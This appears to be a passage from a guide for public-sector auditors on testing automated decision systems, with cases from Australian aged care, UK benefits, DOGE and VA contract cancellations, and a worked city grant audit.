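Australian job seekers have to complete certain activities to keep their income support. A 2022 law change gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a person's payment for failing to do so. Nobody added this decision to the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically, as iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports.

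Officials still decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse, but according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, they never went on to decide whether to cancel the payments. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*. The error went unnoticed from April 2022 to September 2023, when outside lawyers found it while advising on another matter, and the department took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations. An auditor could have found the error quickly by comparing the amended law with the steps on an official's screen.

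### Australia's aged care assessments

In February 2021 a Royal Commission recommended that Australia replace its separate aged care assessment programmes with a single process (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Independent review of IAT trial data*, 2026). The new process uses the Integrated Assessment Tool, which became compulsory in November 2025. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers. One algorithm then sets a funding level for home care, and another sets the person's priority in the queue.

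Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* describes eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and estimates that a one-level mistake raises or lowers a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. It also says that experts estimated how much support each set of answers called for, and that no published study shows whether those estimates match the care people turn out to need.

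The department says the tool is a set of rules, not artificial intelligence, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. That should have made it easy to check, but the department did not publish information about the funding algorithm until 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman couldn't yet say whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result.

A staff guide of May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, and the tool had buttons for doing so, according to HelloCare (2025), an Australian aged care news site. Assessors had lost this power by the time the tool became compulsory. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) traced the ban to page 37 of a user guide and told fellow senators that the rule it referred to didn't mention overriding. The Ombudsman later concluded that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. Both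 can be right, because a rule that doesn't mention overriding doesn't grant the power to do it. An auditor should therefore ask which provision lets the official depart from the output, not which one forbids it.

In February 2026 Sam Rae, the aged care minister, told parliament that the tool didn't replace assessors, and workers disputed this, according to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). Assessors still visited and helped write the support plan, but their judgement affected funding and priority only through the answers they entered. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one family's complaint to the Ombudsman about their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

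A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review by July 2026, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of wrong results. These numbers don't give an error rate. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if the pace stayed similar, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. But people often didn't know how the tool had reached its result, and frail people with a legitimate complaint may have lacked the energy to pursue it.

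### The Ombudsman and the Senate

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April, though HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that the inquiry covered the complaints and not the algorithm. Critics found this limit absurd. The 104-page report, published on 26 October, shows how much a supervisor can find out within it.

Anderson found that the department had run the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, one on explaining automated decisions and letting people challenge them, the other on a body to audit them. In its defence, the department cited 22,000 trials in 2023 and the assessments of 2024–25. Anderson answered that the trials had used earlier versions of the tool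 and legislation. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson's view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent".

The report also found that the department hadn't checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. This matters for the remedy because how well an override works depends on the person using it.

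The investigation didn't test how often the tool's results were clinically wrong. Opposition politicians and campaigners say it regularly underestimates people's needs, which may well be true, but nobody has measured it. Re-deciding a few hundred assessments blind would do much to settle the question.

On 2 July, before the report came out, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. In *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), the Australian Greens welcomed the vote as a defeat for the government. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result they judge to be clinically wrong. According to Aged Care Guide, it would also require decision letters to explain how the agency had used the tool, and would give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right of reassessment if they think the algorithm got it wrong. The governing Labor Party opposed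 the bill, and Rae promised the government's own form of human oversight, as Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

The government's version is narrower. It lets assessors refer doubtful results to the department for review in exceptional circumstances, and it should start in January 2027. Anderson doubted that this would be enough and recommended changing the law so that assessors could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

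On 5 November the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research institute, published *Computer Says No*, which warns that the government risks repeating Robodebt. Its eight recommendations include compulsory audits, a public register of automated systems and an independent body with the power to inspect them, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had introduced a bill on transparency, human oversight and review rights for automated decisions across the federal government, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Late in November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations on home care, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, and called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians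 override the algorithms, which assessors still could not do a year after the launch.

The department can argue that funding is limited and that a fixed rule treats people who give the same answers alike, whereas assessors vary and may give way to a persistent family. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025) also lists consistency among the benefits of well-designed automation. Human discretion can do harm too, as it did when Dutch student finance officials picked by hand whom to check. But these are reasons to record every departure from the algorithm and look for patterns, rather than to ban departures. A ban also removes a source of useful evidence, because each override by a qualified assessor points to a case where the algorithm may be wrong.

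### Signs of a real review

An auditor can test human review without any technical training, because she is testing a person's work. She first checks whether the official can depart from the algorithm's result, a test the Australian tool would have failed within ten minutes. She asks to see the legal provision that allows it, the button on the screen for doing it, and a recent case in which the official used that button.

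Then the auditor asks how many results each official changed. Suppose eight officials at the housing office each handle 1,250 claims. Together they change 100 results, and one official makes 86 of those changes. If the office assigns claims at random, that official either sees problems that her colleagues miss or changes results too readily, and re-deciding a few of her cases will show which.

The auditor can get the time spent per case from the system's log or, if the log doesn't show it, estimate it from the number of decisions and the staff's working hours. An official who approves 240 claims in six hours spends an average of 90 seconds on each. The auditor should have a colleague who knows the work read ten files properly and time it. If that takes 12 minutes a file, the official can't be reading the files as thoroughly. Averages can mislead, since an official may rightly pass simple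 claims in seconds and spend an hour on a hard one, so the auditor should look at the hard claims separately.

Many forms require a reason only when the official departs from the program's output, so agreeing takes less work. The auditor checks whether the office also records reasons for accepting the output, and whether those reasons mention any fact that the program didn't have. Sorting the reasons alphabetically in a spreadsheet groups identical entries. If thousands of rows contain "Reviewed, agree with assessment", officials may be approving outputs without examining each case.

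### What a 1 per cent override rate can hide

None of these signs is conclusive, and the override rate is the easiest to misread. Suppose two housing offices each run 10,000 claims through a program, and officials at each office change 100 of the results.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 110 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs that officials corrected | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that officials accepted | 10 | 900 |
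| Override rate | 1% | 1% |

Office A has an excellent program and officials who catch nine errors in ten. Office B's program is wrong on one claim in ten, and its officials change a result only when a tenant complains. The auditor sees only the bottom row, which both managers will cite as proof that their program is good.

She can tell the offices apart by planting wrong outputs. She prepares ten claims in which the program's result is plainly wrong to anyone who reads the file, and has them put into the officials' normal queue. Office A's officials should catch about nine and Office B's about one. The chance that Office B's officials would catch five or more is less than 1 in 500, so ten claims are enough to separate offices this different. Airports also test their baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-ray screen.

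A senior official has to agree to the test and make sure that no planted decision takes effect. Staff should know that test cases will appear, but not which ones they are. The auditor should also add ten test claims with correct outputs, because an official who has heard about the test may reject everything, which would otherwise look as if he had caught every error. The planted errors should resemble those the program makes. If she plants errors that no reader of the file could notice, like the wrong percentages that Dutch probation officers saw beside their own judgements, she will find that human review is no safeguard against them, and the agency should know that too.

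Planting errors tests the officials, but the auditor can also test their decisions by having two reviewers decide again a random sample of 59 claims that the officials accepted. In Office A, she has a 94 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. In Office B, she would expect to find about five, and has less than a 1 in 250 chance of finding none.

The two tests can give different results. If the 59 decisions are right and the officials miss all ten planted errors, the program works well but the review does not catch errors. Tenants are not being harmed yet, but nobody will notice when an update makes the program worse. The 100 overrides also need checking, since officials may have changed correct results into wrong ones.

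### Before and after

Planted errors show whether officials notice mistakes, but not whether the output sways their judgement on ordinary claims. To test that, the office can, for a fortnight, hide the output on each claim until the official has recorded a provisional decision, then show it and let the official revise the decision.

Suppose he does this for 200 claims and at first disagrees with the program on 40. The auditor's reviewers later find that the program was right on 24 of these and the official on 16. If he switched to the program's answer on all 40, he avoided 24 mistakes and made 16 new ones. The office got eight more decisions right than he would have alone, but his final answers were identical to the program's, so it could have had the same results without him. If he switched on the 24 and kept his own answer on the 16, he did what the agency says he does.

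People work more carefully when they know someone is measuring them, so the fortnight probably shows the official at his best. If he defers to the algorithm every time even then, the agency can't rely on him as its check. If he does well, the auditor can compare his override rate and minutes per claim with those of an ordinary month afterwards. A sharp drop in both would suggest that he stopped reviewing carefully when she left.

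## How can an auditor tell whether acting on the output was prudent?

To judge whether an agency acted prudently on a system's output, an auditor has to find out what the agency gained, what it spent, who else paid, and what would have happened if it had acted differently. The auditor can't learn any of this from the system's accuracy. Officials can review every flag carefully and still waste public money, because reviews cost money.

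### One system and three alternatives

Suppose a benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are wrong. It pays $400,000 a year for a system that flags 5,000 claims, and 1,000 of those are wrong. The agency saves $800 for each wrong claim that staff find and spends $60 on each review. It stops payment during a review, which costs an honest claimant $30 in late fees, phone calls and time.

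This system misses 1,000 wrong claims and flags 4,000 correct ones, so it classifies 95 per cent of claims correctly. A system that never flagged anything would classify 98 per cent correctly but find none of the wrong claims.

The agency could also check nobody, check 5,000 claims at random, or check 5,000 claims that meet a simple written rule, such as a missing payslip and a recent move. Suppose the rule costs $20,000 a year to run and finds 700 wrong claims.

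| | No checks | Random checks | Written rule | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims found | 0 | 100 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Savings | $0 | $80,000 | $560,000 | $800,000 |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of choosing the claims | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| **Result for the agency** | $0 | −$220,000 | $240,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost to honest claimants | $0 | $147,000 | $129,000 | $120,000 |
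| **Result after claimants' costs** | $0 | −$367,000 | $111,000 | −$20,000 |

An agency that wants its system to look good will compare it with random checks, because the system finds ten times as many wrong claims as random checks do. Compared with no checks, the system gains the agency $100,000, but this becomes a net loss of $20,000 if claimants' costs are included. Compared with the written rule, it finds 300 more wrong claims, worth $240,000, but costs $380,000 more to run.

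The comparison determines the finding, so the auditor should choose what to compare the system against before she sees the results. The fairest comparison is with what the agency would have done without the system, which is usually what it did the year before. She should also include one cheap alternative, because a prudent buyer would have considered one.

She also has to decide whether the claimants' $30 counts. A benefits agency exists to pay people correctly and on time, so a scheme that delays 4,000 correct payments is partly failing at its job. A finance ministry may say that only public money matters, so she can publish the result with and without the claimants' costs. She doesn't need to know those costs exactly. The agency's $100,000 gain works out at $25 for each honest claimant it held up, so if a suspended payment costs them more than that on average, claimants lose more than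 the agency gains.

The average can also hide waste. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 flagged claims with the lowest scores are wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $60,000 and saves $40,000. If the agency raised the threshold to exclude them, the overall result after claimants' costs would go from a loss of $20,000 to a gain of $28,500, with no new software. A review pays for itself only if the chance of finding a wrong claim is above 7.5 per cent ($60 divided by $800), or about 11 per cent with the claimants' costs included. The auditor should therefore check how often flags were right at each score level.

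### Checking some people at random

The agency in the example knows how many of its 5,000 flagged claims were wrong, but not how many of the other 95,000 were. Reviewing some claims at random, whatever their scores, would show this, as random visits did for the Dutch student finance agency.

Among 1,000 random claims, staff should find about 20 wrong ones, which would put the year's total between 1,200 and 3,100 (with 95 per cent confidence). This rough estimate is enough to show that the flags do far better than chance and that the system misses many wrong claims. The reviews cost $60,000 and save $16,000, so the information costs $44,000, about a ninth of the system's yearly price. The agency should keep paying the randomly selected claimants while it checks their claims, since it has no reason to suspect them.

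The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a control group like this. Since May 2022 it has used a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, its main benefit for working-age people. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), caseworkers receive a mix of high-risk and control-group requests, with the risk score removed. The DWP found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection.

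Whether it saves money to review requests flagged by a model that is three times better than chance depends on how common fraud is. If 2 per cent of all requests were fraudulent, the model's flags would be right 6 per cent of the time, and at the costs in the example the reviews would lose money. If 5 per cent were fraudulent, the flags would be right 15 per cent of the time and the reviews would save money.

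The DWP estimates that the model saved £4.4 million over its first three financial years. It has no estimate of the model's cost, which it can't separate from its other spending on data analytics, so nobody can tell whether the model pays for itself. The savings are also tiny compared with the £6.7 billion that the DWP overpaid in Universal Credit in 2025–26 alone, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). In the same year, the DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million because it didn't account for income from other benefits, which its own records show. Connecting those records may well be a better investment than another model.

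The harm to claimants looks small but falls unevenly. The median delay for a flagged request was one day, but people who ask for an advance tend to need the money quickly. For each group, the DWP compared how often the model flagged requests with how often caseworkers then confirmed fraud, and found that the model flagged claimants aged 45 and over, and those who weren't UK nationals, too often. Of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, the DWP could test only age, because too few claimants had answered its voluntary questionnaire.

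Universal Credit overpayments fell from 12.4 per cent of spending in 2023–24 to 9.7 per cent in 2024–25 and 8.5 per cent in 2025–26. The DWP measures them by sampling claims, so the fall is probably real, but it can't be credited to the advances model. Most of the latest drop came from less fraud over earnings, such as self-employed people under-reporting their income, and the DWP was still developing its model for that type of fraud in late 2025. The auditors qualified the department's accounts for the 38th year running.

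### When the rules seem to do worse than chance

A much larger DWP programme, Targeted Case Review, uses simple rules to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review. By March 2025 staff had reviewed 1.15 million claims at a cost of about £358 million, and the DWP put the savings at £581 million, or about £1.62 for each pound spent. In 2023 the civil service expected departments in general to get back £3 for each pound spent fighting fraud, though it didn't hold the DWP to this. The DWP's ratio may improve, because some of the savings from these reviews will arrive in later years.

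In 2024–25 the reviews found errors in 20 per cent of cases, while the DWP's annual random sample found them in 24 per cent. On those figures, the department's rules were no better than random selection at picking out cases with errors.

The DWP answers that the random sample counts any mistake of 10p or more, while the reviews look for bigger ones. That is plausible, and according to the department's own equality analysis, targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error than the department otherwise would. The programme also reviews some claims at random, so an auditor could settle the question by comparing those with the targeted ones. She could have the same staff apply the same threshold to both groups, and measure the pounds of error found per review rather than the number of errors.

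The department is now testing a machine-learning model to choose claims for the programme, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Critics object that only 21 per cent of reviews find an error, but at the costs in the example, reviews would be well worthwhile even at a rate of 20 per cent. The objection is stronger if being reviewed is a heavy burden on the other 79 per cent. In the trial, the DWP could let the model choose some claims, the old rules others, and a random draw the rest. It would then know within months which method brings in the most money and which inconveniences the largest number of honest claimants.

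### What counts as a saving

The $800 is the least certain figure in the example. Agencies usually add the past overpayment they expect to recover to the future overpayments they think they have prevented. The second amount depends on a guess about how long the error would have lasted.

Suppose the $800 is made up of $300 that the agency will recover and $100 a month that it would otherwise have kept paying for five months. If the errors would have lasted only three months, catching each one saves $600. The system then loses $100,000, even without counting the claimants' costs.

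The DWP calculates savings in this way too. In 2023–24 it changed its assumptions about how much it would recover, how long errors would have lasted, and how many people drop their claims once it starts asking questions. As a result, each overpayment it detected from 2024–25 onwards counted as a larger saving. Its reported savings rose from £1.35 billion to £2.0 billion that year, beating the target, but some of the rise may come from the new assumptions. Counting dropped claims as savings is also risky, because some of the people who dropped them may have been entitled to the money.

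An auditor can check these assumptions without modelling by looking at how long past errors lasted before claimants reported them and how much of the debt the agency has collected. She can then recalculate the savings for earlier years on the new assumptions, so that the years are comparable.

### A trial period, and changing it afterwards

A random sample shows how many claims are wrong, but not whether the new system beats the old procedure. To find that out, the agency can run both for a few months. In the example, it could take 25,000 claims and send half, chosen at random, through the system and the other half through the written rule. Each would pick about 625 for review, and staff would find about 125 wrong claims in the first half and 88 in the second. The system's 37 additional wrong claims would be worth $29,600, or about $240,000 when scaled to a full year. The agency would learn,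 before signing a long contract, that the system isn't worth an extra $380,000.

Trials also help with claims of success when there is no obvious comparison. The DWP uses a model to predict which child maintenance payments are about to break down, and estimates that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. If caseworkers got the model's warnings for only a random half of the cases, an auditor could check that estimate by comparing arrears in the two halves.

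A trial, like an outcome test, covers only the version that the agency tried. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, compared Child Benefit records with airline data to find claimants who had left the country. A pilot in 2024 prevented an estimated £15 million in wrong payments. For the full rollout in August 2025, HMRC dropped an early check of payroll records, which would have shown that many of the flagged claimants were working in the UK. The rollout saved £60 million, but HMRC also suspended payments without warning to more than 8,000 people who were entitled to them, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud and error*.

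HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants by April 2026. An auditor who counted only what appeared in HMRC's accounts would put the cost of more than 8,000 wrongful suspensions at about 40p each. Even at £500 each, the total would be a little over £4 million, so the rollout was probably still better than doing nothing. But it compared badly with the obvious alternative of running the same rollout with the payroll check left in. HMRC had made no formal risk assessment of its decisions, and it put the check back within weeks of the problems starting.

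Since March 2026 HMRC has also given people a month to prove that they are eligible before it stops their money. How an agency acts on a flag can matter as much as the flag itself. Suppose the agency in the example kept paying claimants during a review that takes a week. It would lose another $25 on each wrong claim, or $25,000 in all, but the cost to each honest claimant might fall from $30 to $5, which would reduce the total from $120,000 to $20,000. With the same errors, the system would then produce a net gain of $55,000 instead of a net loss of $20,000.

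### Following a claimed saving to the money

When an agency says it has saved money by cancelling something, the auditor can check the claim against the records. Suppose a contract allows spending of up to $10 million, and the agency has committed $2 million when it cancels and announces savings of $8 million. If it had planned to spend only another $3 million, and it pays the contractor $200,000 to settle and buys $2 million of the same service elsewhere, it has saved $800,000.

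DOGE, the cost-cutting unit that drew up the list of humanities grants to cancel, published its savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. DOGE said it calculated contract savings as in the example, by subtracting the amount committed from the total value. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) reports that DOGE didn't follow this method for most of the contract savings it listed, and that GAO had too little information to verify the method behind 96 per cent of the grant savings. The page claimed $113 million from ended leases, but its entries added up to $53.5 million, and 108 of the 264 leases were already set to end when DOGE began. DOGE didn't answer GAO's questions.

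The largest errors were easy to find. DOGE claimed $1.76 billion in savings from ending a contract for computer services at military hospitals and clinics. Officials there told GAO that they had not ended it, and Military Times' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion by terminating a military health IT* (2026) reports that procurement records also showed no termination. El Cronista's *DOGE Claimed $1.76 Billion in Savings From a Military Health IT Contract* reports that federal data showed no termination for 2,503 contracts, with combined claimed savings of $27.4 billion.

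Replacement costs are easier to miss because they appear under other contracts. The Department of Homeland Security said that ending nearly 440 contracts would avoid about $10.5 billion in costs, nearly all of it on IT. It still needed the IT and spent $1.7 billion on it through other contracts, according to FedScoop's *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money* (2026). As far as the auditors reported, most of these cuts had nothing to do with an algorithm, but the same check works for cuts that do.

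### The "munchable" contracts

At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for former soldiers, DOGE did use a language model. In June 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the code and examined it with outside experts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, had started work on 17 March and finished a first version the next day. His program fed contracts to an older OpenAI model and asked it to label as "munchable" those that the VA could cancel. The model gave that label to more than 2,000 contracts.

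The program also used the model to find each contract's value, although public databases already held the correct figures. The model returned $34 million each for about 1,100 contracts, some worth as little as $35,000. It received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, roughly the first few pages. The instructions exempted "direct patient care" but didn't explain which supporting work the hospitals depend on, so the model marked internet connections as munchable. ProPublica also found that the model had marked a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients as munchable, even though it had filled in every field for that contract as "not found".

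The VA replied that its employees, including contracting experts, review every contract several times before ending it. Lavingia said that VA staff had later corrected the wrong values and that nobody ended a contract without human review. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, but that doesn't show that the list caused the cancellations.

The VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reviewed the whole cancellation drive in September 2026. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the VA told Congress it had ended contracts worth $120.9 billion, when the actual total was about $1.1 billion. One contract listed at more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million. A VA official blamed a department dashboard that miscalculated values, rather than the model. The drive began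 before Lavingia arrived, and on 21 February 2025 officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contracts.

The $1.1 billion is the full value of the contracts, including whatever the VA had already paid, so it doesn't measure savings. The inspector general didn't calculate the savings, though the VA says they exceed $1 billion. The VA had agreed to pay about $10.6 million to settle 117 of the contracts. It had also brought back 100 contracts after ending them, nearly one in five of those it ended. Politico had earlier searched federal records for the $932 million that DOGE claimed for the VA and found $132 million, according to an excerpt on the blog The Jackpot.

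The inspector general found that contracting officials had generally followed federal purchasing rules, so much of this may have been lawful even if the VA cannot show that it was worth doing.

### What a careful official would have tried first

Officials often complain, with some justification, that auditors judge them with hindsight. If the benefits agency had run a proper trial, expected to find 1,300 wrong claims a year, and found only 1,000 because fraudsters changed their methods, it would have acted prudently but been unlucky. If it had relied on the vendor's brochure instead, it would have been imprudent even if the system had made money.

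The auditor should therefore judge the decision by what the official knew when he acted and what he could easily have found out, not by how things turned out. In the VA's case, officials knew or could easily have found out a great deal. These tests need no special skill, and the times are rough guesses.

| Test before using the list | Fault it would probably have shown | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the contracts by value | About 1,100 contracts at exactly $34 million | Minutes |
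| Submit a blank document | A contract marked munchable on no information | Minutes |
| Submit ten contracts that hospitals can't do without | Internet service and lift maintenance marked munchable | An hour |
| Look up 30 values in the public database | Wrong values | Two hours |
| Have a contracting officer read 20 flagged contracts in full | Judgements based on the first few pages | Two or three days |

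If one value in ten was wrong, 30 lookups would have had a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one error. Nothing in the table depends on later events, because the database, the full contracts and the model were all available in March 2025.

Lavingia blamed a lack of time and proper tools. The president had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia put the number at 90,000. The deadline explains why nobody read all of them, but the tests would have fitted into a week. Reading the 2,000 that the model had marked, at an hour each, would have taken 50 people one working week. Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". If the VA's staff corrected the values before anyone acted, they did what a careful official should. An auditor can check this by asking for the corrected list and its date.

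The auditor should also check which errors the agency fixed. ProPublica found that the only past mistakes corrected in Lavingia's instructions were contracts the model had failed to mark. Nobody seems to have added a correction for contracts it had marked wrongly. An official who counts only missed savings as errors will get a longer list of contracts with each revision, and it will look like progress. Agencies can also give errors little weight when buying a system. In Ontario, the accuracy of medical notes was worth 4 per cent of the points.

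When an agency decides whether to keep using an algorithm, it can no longer argue that problems were visible only in hindsight. After a year, it should have its own figures for flags, errors, reviews and complaints. Many agencies won't, since European audit offices have found that governments measure the impact of AI poorly, but by then the missing figures are the agency's own fault. The auditor should treat the renewal as a new decision and ignore money the agency has already spent and can't recover. If the benefits agency could still cancel the $400,000 for next year and the written rule was available, it would need a good reason to pay.

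## What supervisors without technical training can do themselves

A supervisor who cannot program can do most of the checks described so far. Auditors needed only a spreadsheet to find the wrong Dutch probation scores, and only a public database to find the wrong contract values at Veterans Affairs. The judge in the humanities case relied on emails, office files and testimony.

### Which methods need a specialist

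In the table, a "generalist" is an auditor who knows the law governing the decision and can use a spreadsheet. "With guidance" means she also needs a page of instructions and someone to phone when a result looks odd. The last column is a judgement, and a confident generalist may be able to do more than it indicates.

| Method | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | Access needed | Who can do it |
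|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the action with the law | Nobody had the power, or officials skipped a condition | That the output was right | Statute, file, emails | Generalist |
| Compare the system's question with the legal test | The agency decided something other than what the law asks | That the answers were wrong | Prompt, rules, or a description of what the score predicts | Generalist |
| Ask for reasons without the output | The decision has no reason | That the person was entitled | File, responsible official | Generalist |
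| Decide a random sample again | How often decisions are wrong | Why, or that rare faults are absent | Full list of decisions, case files | Generalist with guidance |
| Enter invented cases | The program breaks a particular rule | That it handles other cases correctly | Copy of the live system | Generalist |
| Change one fact and rerun | That fact affects the output | That no other fact stands in for it | Copy of the live system | Generalist with guidance |
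| Compare groups | Unequal treatment, and at which step | The cause, or whether the law allows it | Data on who belongs to which group | Specialist, if the data need linking |
| Test the controls | Nobody tested, approved or monitored the system | That outputs are right | Logs, contract, test reports | Generalist with guidance |
| Recalculate a written formula | The recorded score is wrong | That the formula is any good | Formula, inputs, recorded score | Generalist with guidance |
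| Rerun a language model | How typical the recorded answer was | Why the model gave it | Exact prompt, version, settings | Generalist with guidance |
| Rerun a learned model | The score came from that model | That the model is sound | Saved model, data from that day | Specialist |
| Read an after-the-fact explanation | Which cases to test next | That a fact influenced the decision | Method, settings, reference group | Generalist with guidance |
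| Plant wrong outputs | Whether officials notice errors | How many errors the program makes | A senior official's consent | Generalist with guidance |
| Compare costs with an alternative | Whether the agency could expect a gain | That the action was lawful | Costs, results, last year's figures | Generalist with guidance |
| Retrain the model or check a cryptographic proof | Where the model or the score came from | That using it was lawful or prudent | Training data and settings, or the supplier's proofs | Specialist |

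Few of the methods need a specialist, and none of those is the natural place to start.

### In what order

The checks below start with those that take the least time, especially those that cover everyone affected. If the agency had no power to act, an auditor can establish this in a day, and the finding applies to every case.

| Step | Stop and report if | Call a specialist if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal basis | No provision allows the action, or the wrong person took it | The provision is unclear (call a lawyer) |
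| 2. Question asked of the system | It differs from the legal test, and nobody applied that test afterwards | Nobody can put into words what the model predicts |
| 3. Records | The agency can't show which facts and output lay behind its decisions | The logs exist but nobody can read them |
| 4. Sample of decisions | Errors exceed the limit she set beforehand | Errors cluster in one group of people |
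| 5. Human review | Officials can't change the output, or miss planted errors | Differences in the officials' caseloads may explain the figures |
| 6. Recalculation | Recorded scores don't match | The agency disputes the mismatch, or the model won't fit in a spreadsheet |
| 7. Cost | The agency never compared the system with an alternative | The saving depends on a forecast |

Stopping means ending the tests and writing down the finding. The supervisor continues only if another step could change her recommendation, for example if the agency replies that its decisions would have been the same anyway. If people are going without money in the meantime, she should tell the senior official within days and leave the full report for later.

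A supervisor who finds no problems in the first two steps should still go on to the third, examining the records, because the Dutch probation tool would have passed the first two. She should ask for the records on the first day, before anyone tidies them up.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose a city gives a €4,000 grant for urgent home repairs to every household that meets the conditions in a by-law. In 2025 it received 4,000 applications. A supplier's program gave each application a risk score from 0 to 100, and the city withheld the grant from 320 households whose applications scored above 70. One of these households shows the city's auditor a letter that says, "Our system rated your application high risk, and we have put your payment on hold."

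The auditor writes to the city's chief executive:

> Please send me the following by 16 March: the legal provision under which the city withholds these grants and the name of the official who decides; the supplier contract and any description of what the score measures; a list of all applications since 1 January 2025, taken from the payment system, with dates, scores and outcomes; the complete files of the 320 households; and the working files, emails and messages of everyone who chose the threshold or handled these cases. Please tell your staff and the supplier today to keep everything connected with the program, including old versions.

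The by-law lets the head of housing hold a payment for up to six weeks while the city investigates "a specific doubt" about the application. None of the 320 files records a doubt other than the score. The auditor sorts the list by date and sees that the city has held 290 of the payments for more than six weeks.

After two weeks, she has a finding about legality without knowing anything about the program. Some of these people have leaking roofs, so she writes to the chief executive that afternoon.

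The city's lawyer makes two replies. One is that a high score is itself a specific doubt. But the supplier's brochure describes the score as the likelihood of irregularities "based on comparable applications in other cities", so it is an estimate from other people's applications. The auditor's own lawyer agrees that the by-law means a doubt about the application being decided. Even if the city's argument were right, it would not justify the 290 payments past the deadline.

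The lawyer also replies that the city would have refused these households anyway. To check this factual claim, the auditor draws 60 of the 320 cases at random. Two colleagues who know the by-law decide them again without seeing the scores, and agree that 42 households, or 70 per cent, met every condition. The estimate for all 320 cases is roughly 57 to 80 per cent, or between 180 and 260 households.

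The city also says that officials review every flag. According to the log, the program flagged 326 applications and officials released six, each after a councillor had complained.

The auditor asks the supplier for the formula, and the supplier refuses. But the city's staff can still use the program, so she has them re-enter 20 of the withheld applications in a test account. Seventeen get the same score as before. The other three get different scores, and the supplier explains that it updated the model in the summer and kept no copy of the old one. When staff change only the postcode to that of a wealthier district, five of the 20 scores drop below 70.

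Five cases are a reason to call a statistician to compare districts and groups across all 4,000 applications, but they don't prove discrimination. The auditor leaves that comparison for a second report so that it doesn't delay the first.

Finally, she checks the city's claim to its council that the program saved €1.28 million (320 × €4,000). The city seems to owe about 70 per cent of that, or €0.9 million. The program probably caught about 96 ineligible households, but the sample is consistent with anything from 60 to 140. The year before, officials who read the files refused 85 of a similar number of applications. The program costs €90,000 a year and may or may not have saved that much, so she writes that the city has not shown a saving, not that the program lost money.

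Her main finding reads:

> In 2025 the city withheld repair grants from 320 households because a supplier's program scored them above 70. The by-law allows the city to hold a payment for up to six weeks while it investigates a specific doubt. No file records such a doubt, and the city held 290 payments for longer than six weeks. We reassessed 60 randomly chosen cases and found that 42 households met every condition. We estimate that the city owes grants to between 180 and 260 of the 320 households. It should decide all 320 applications on their facts within one month and pay those who qualify.

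The word "algorithm" doesn't appear, and the finding would be the same if the city had picked the households from a hat.

### What to write when the supplier refuses

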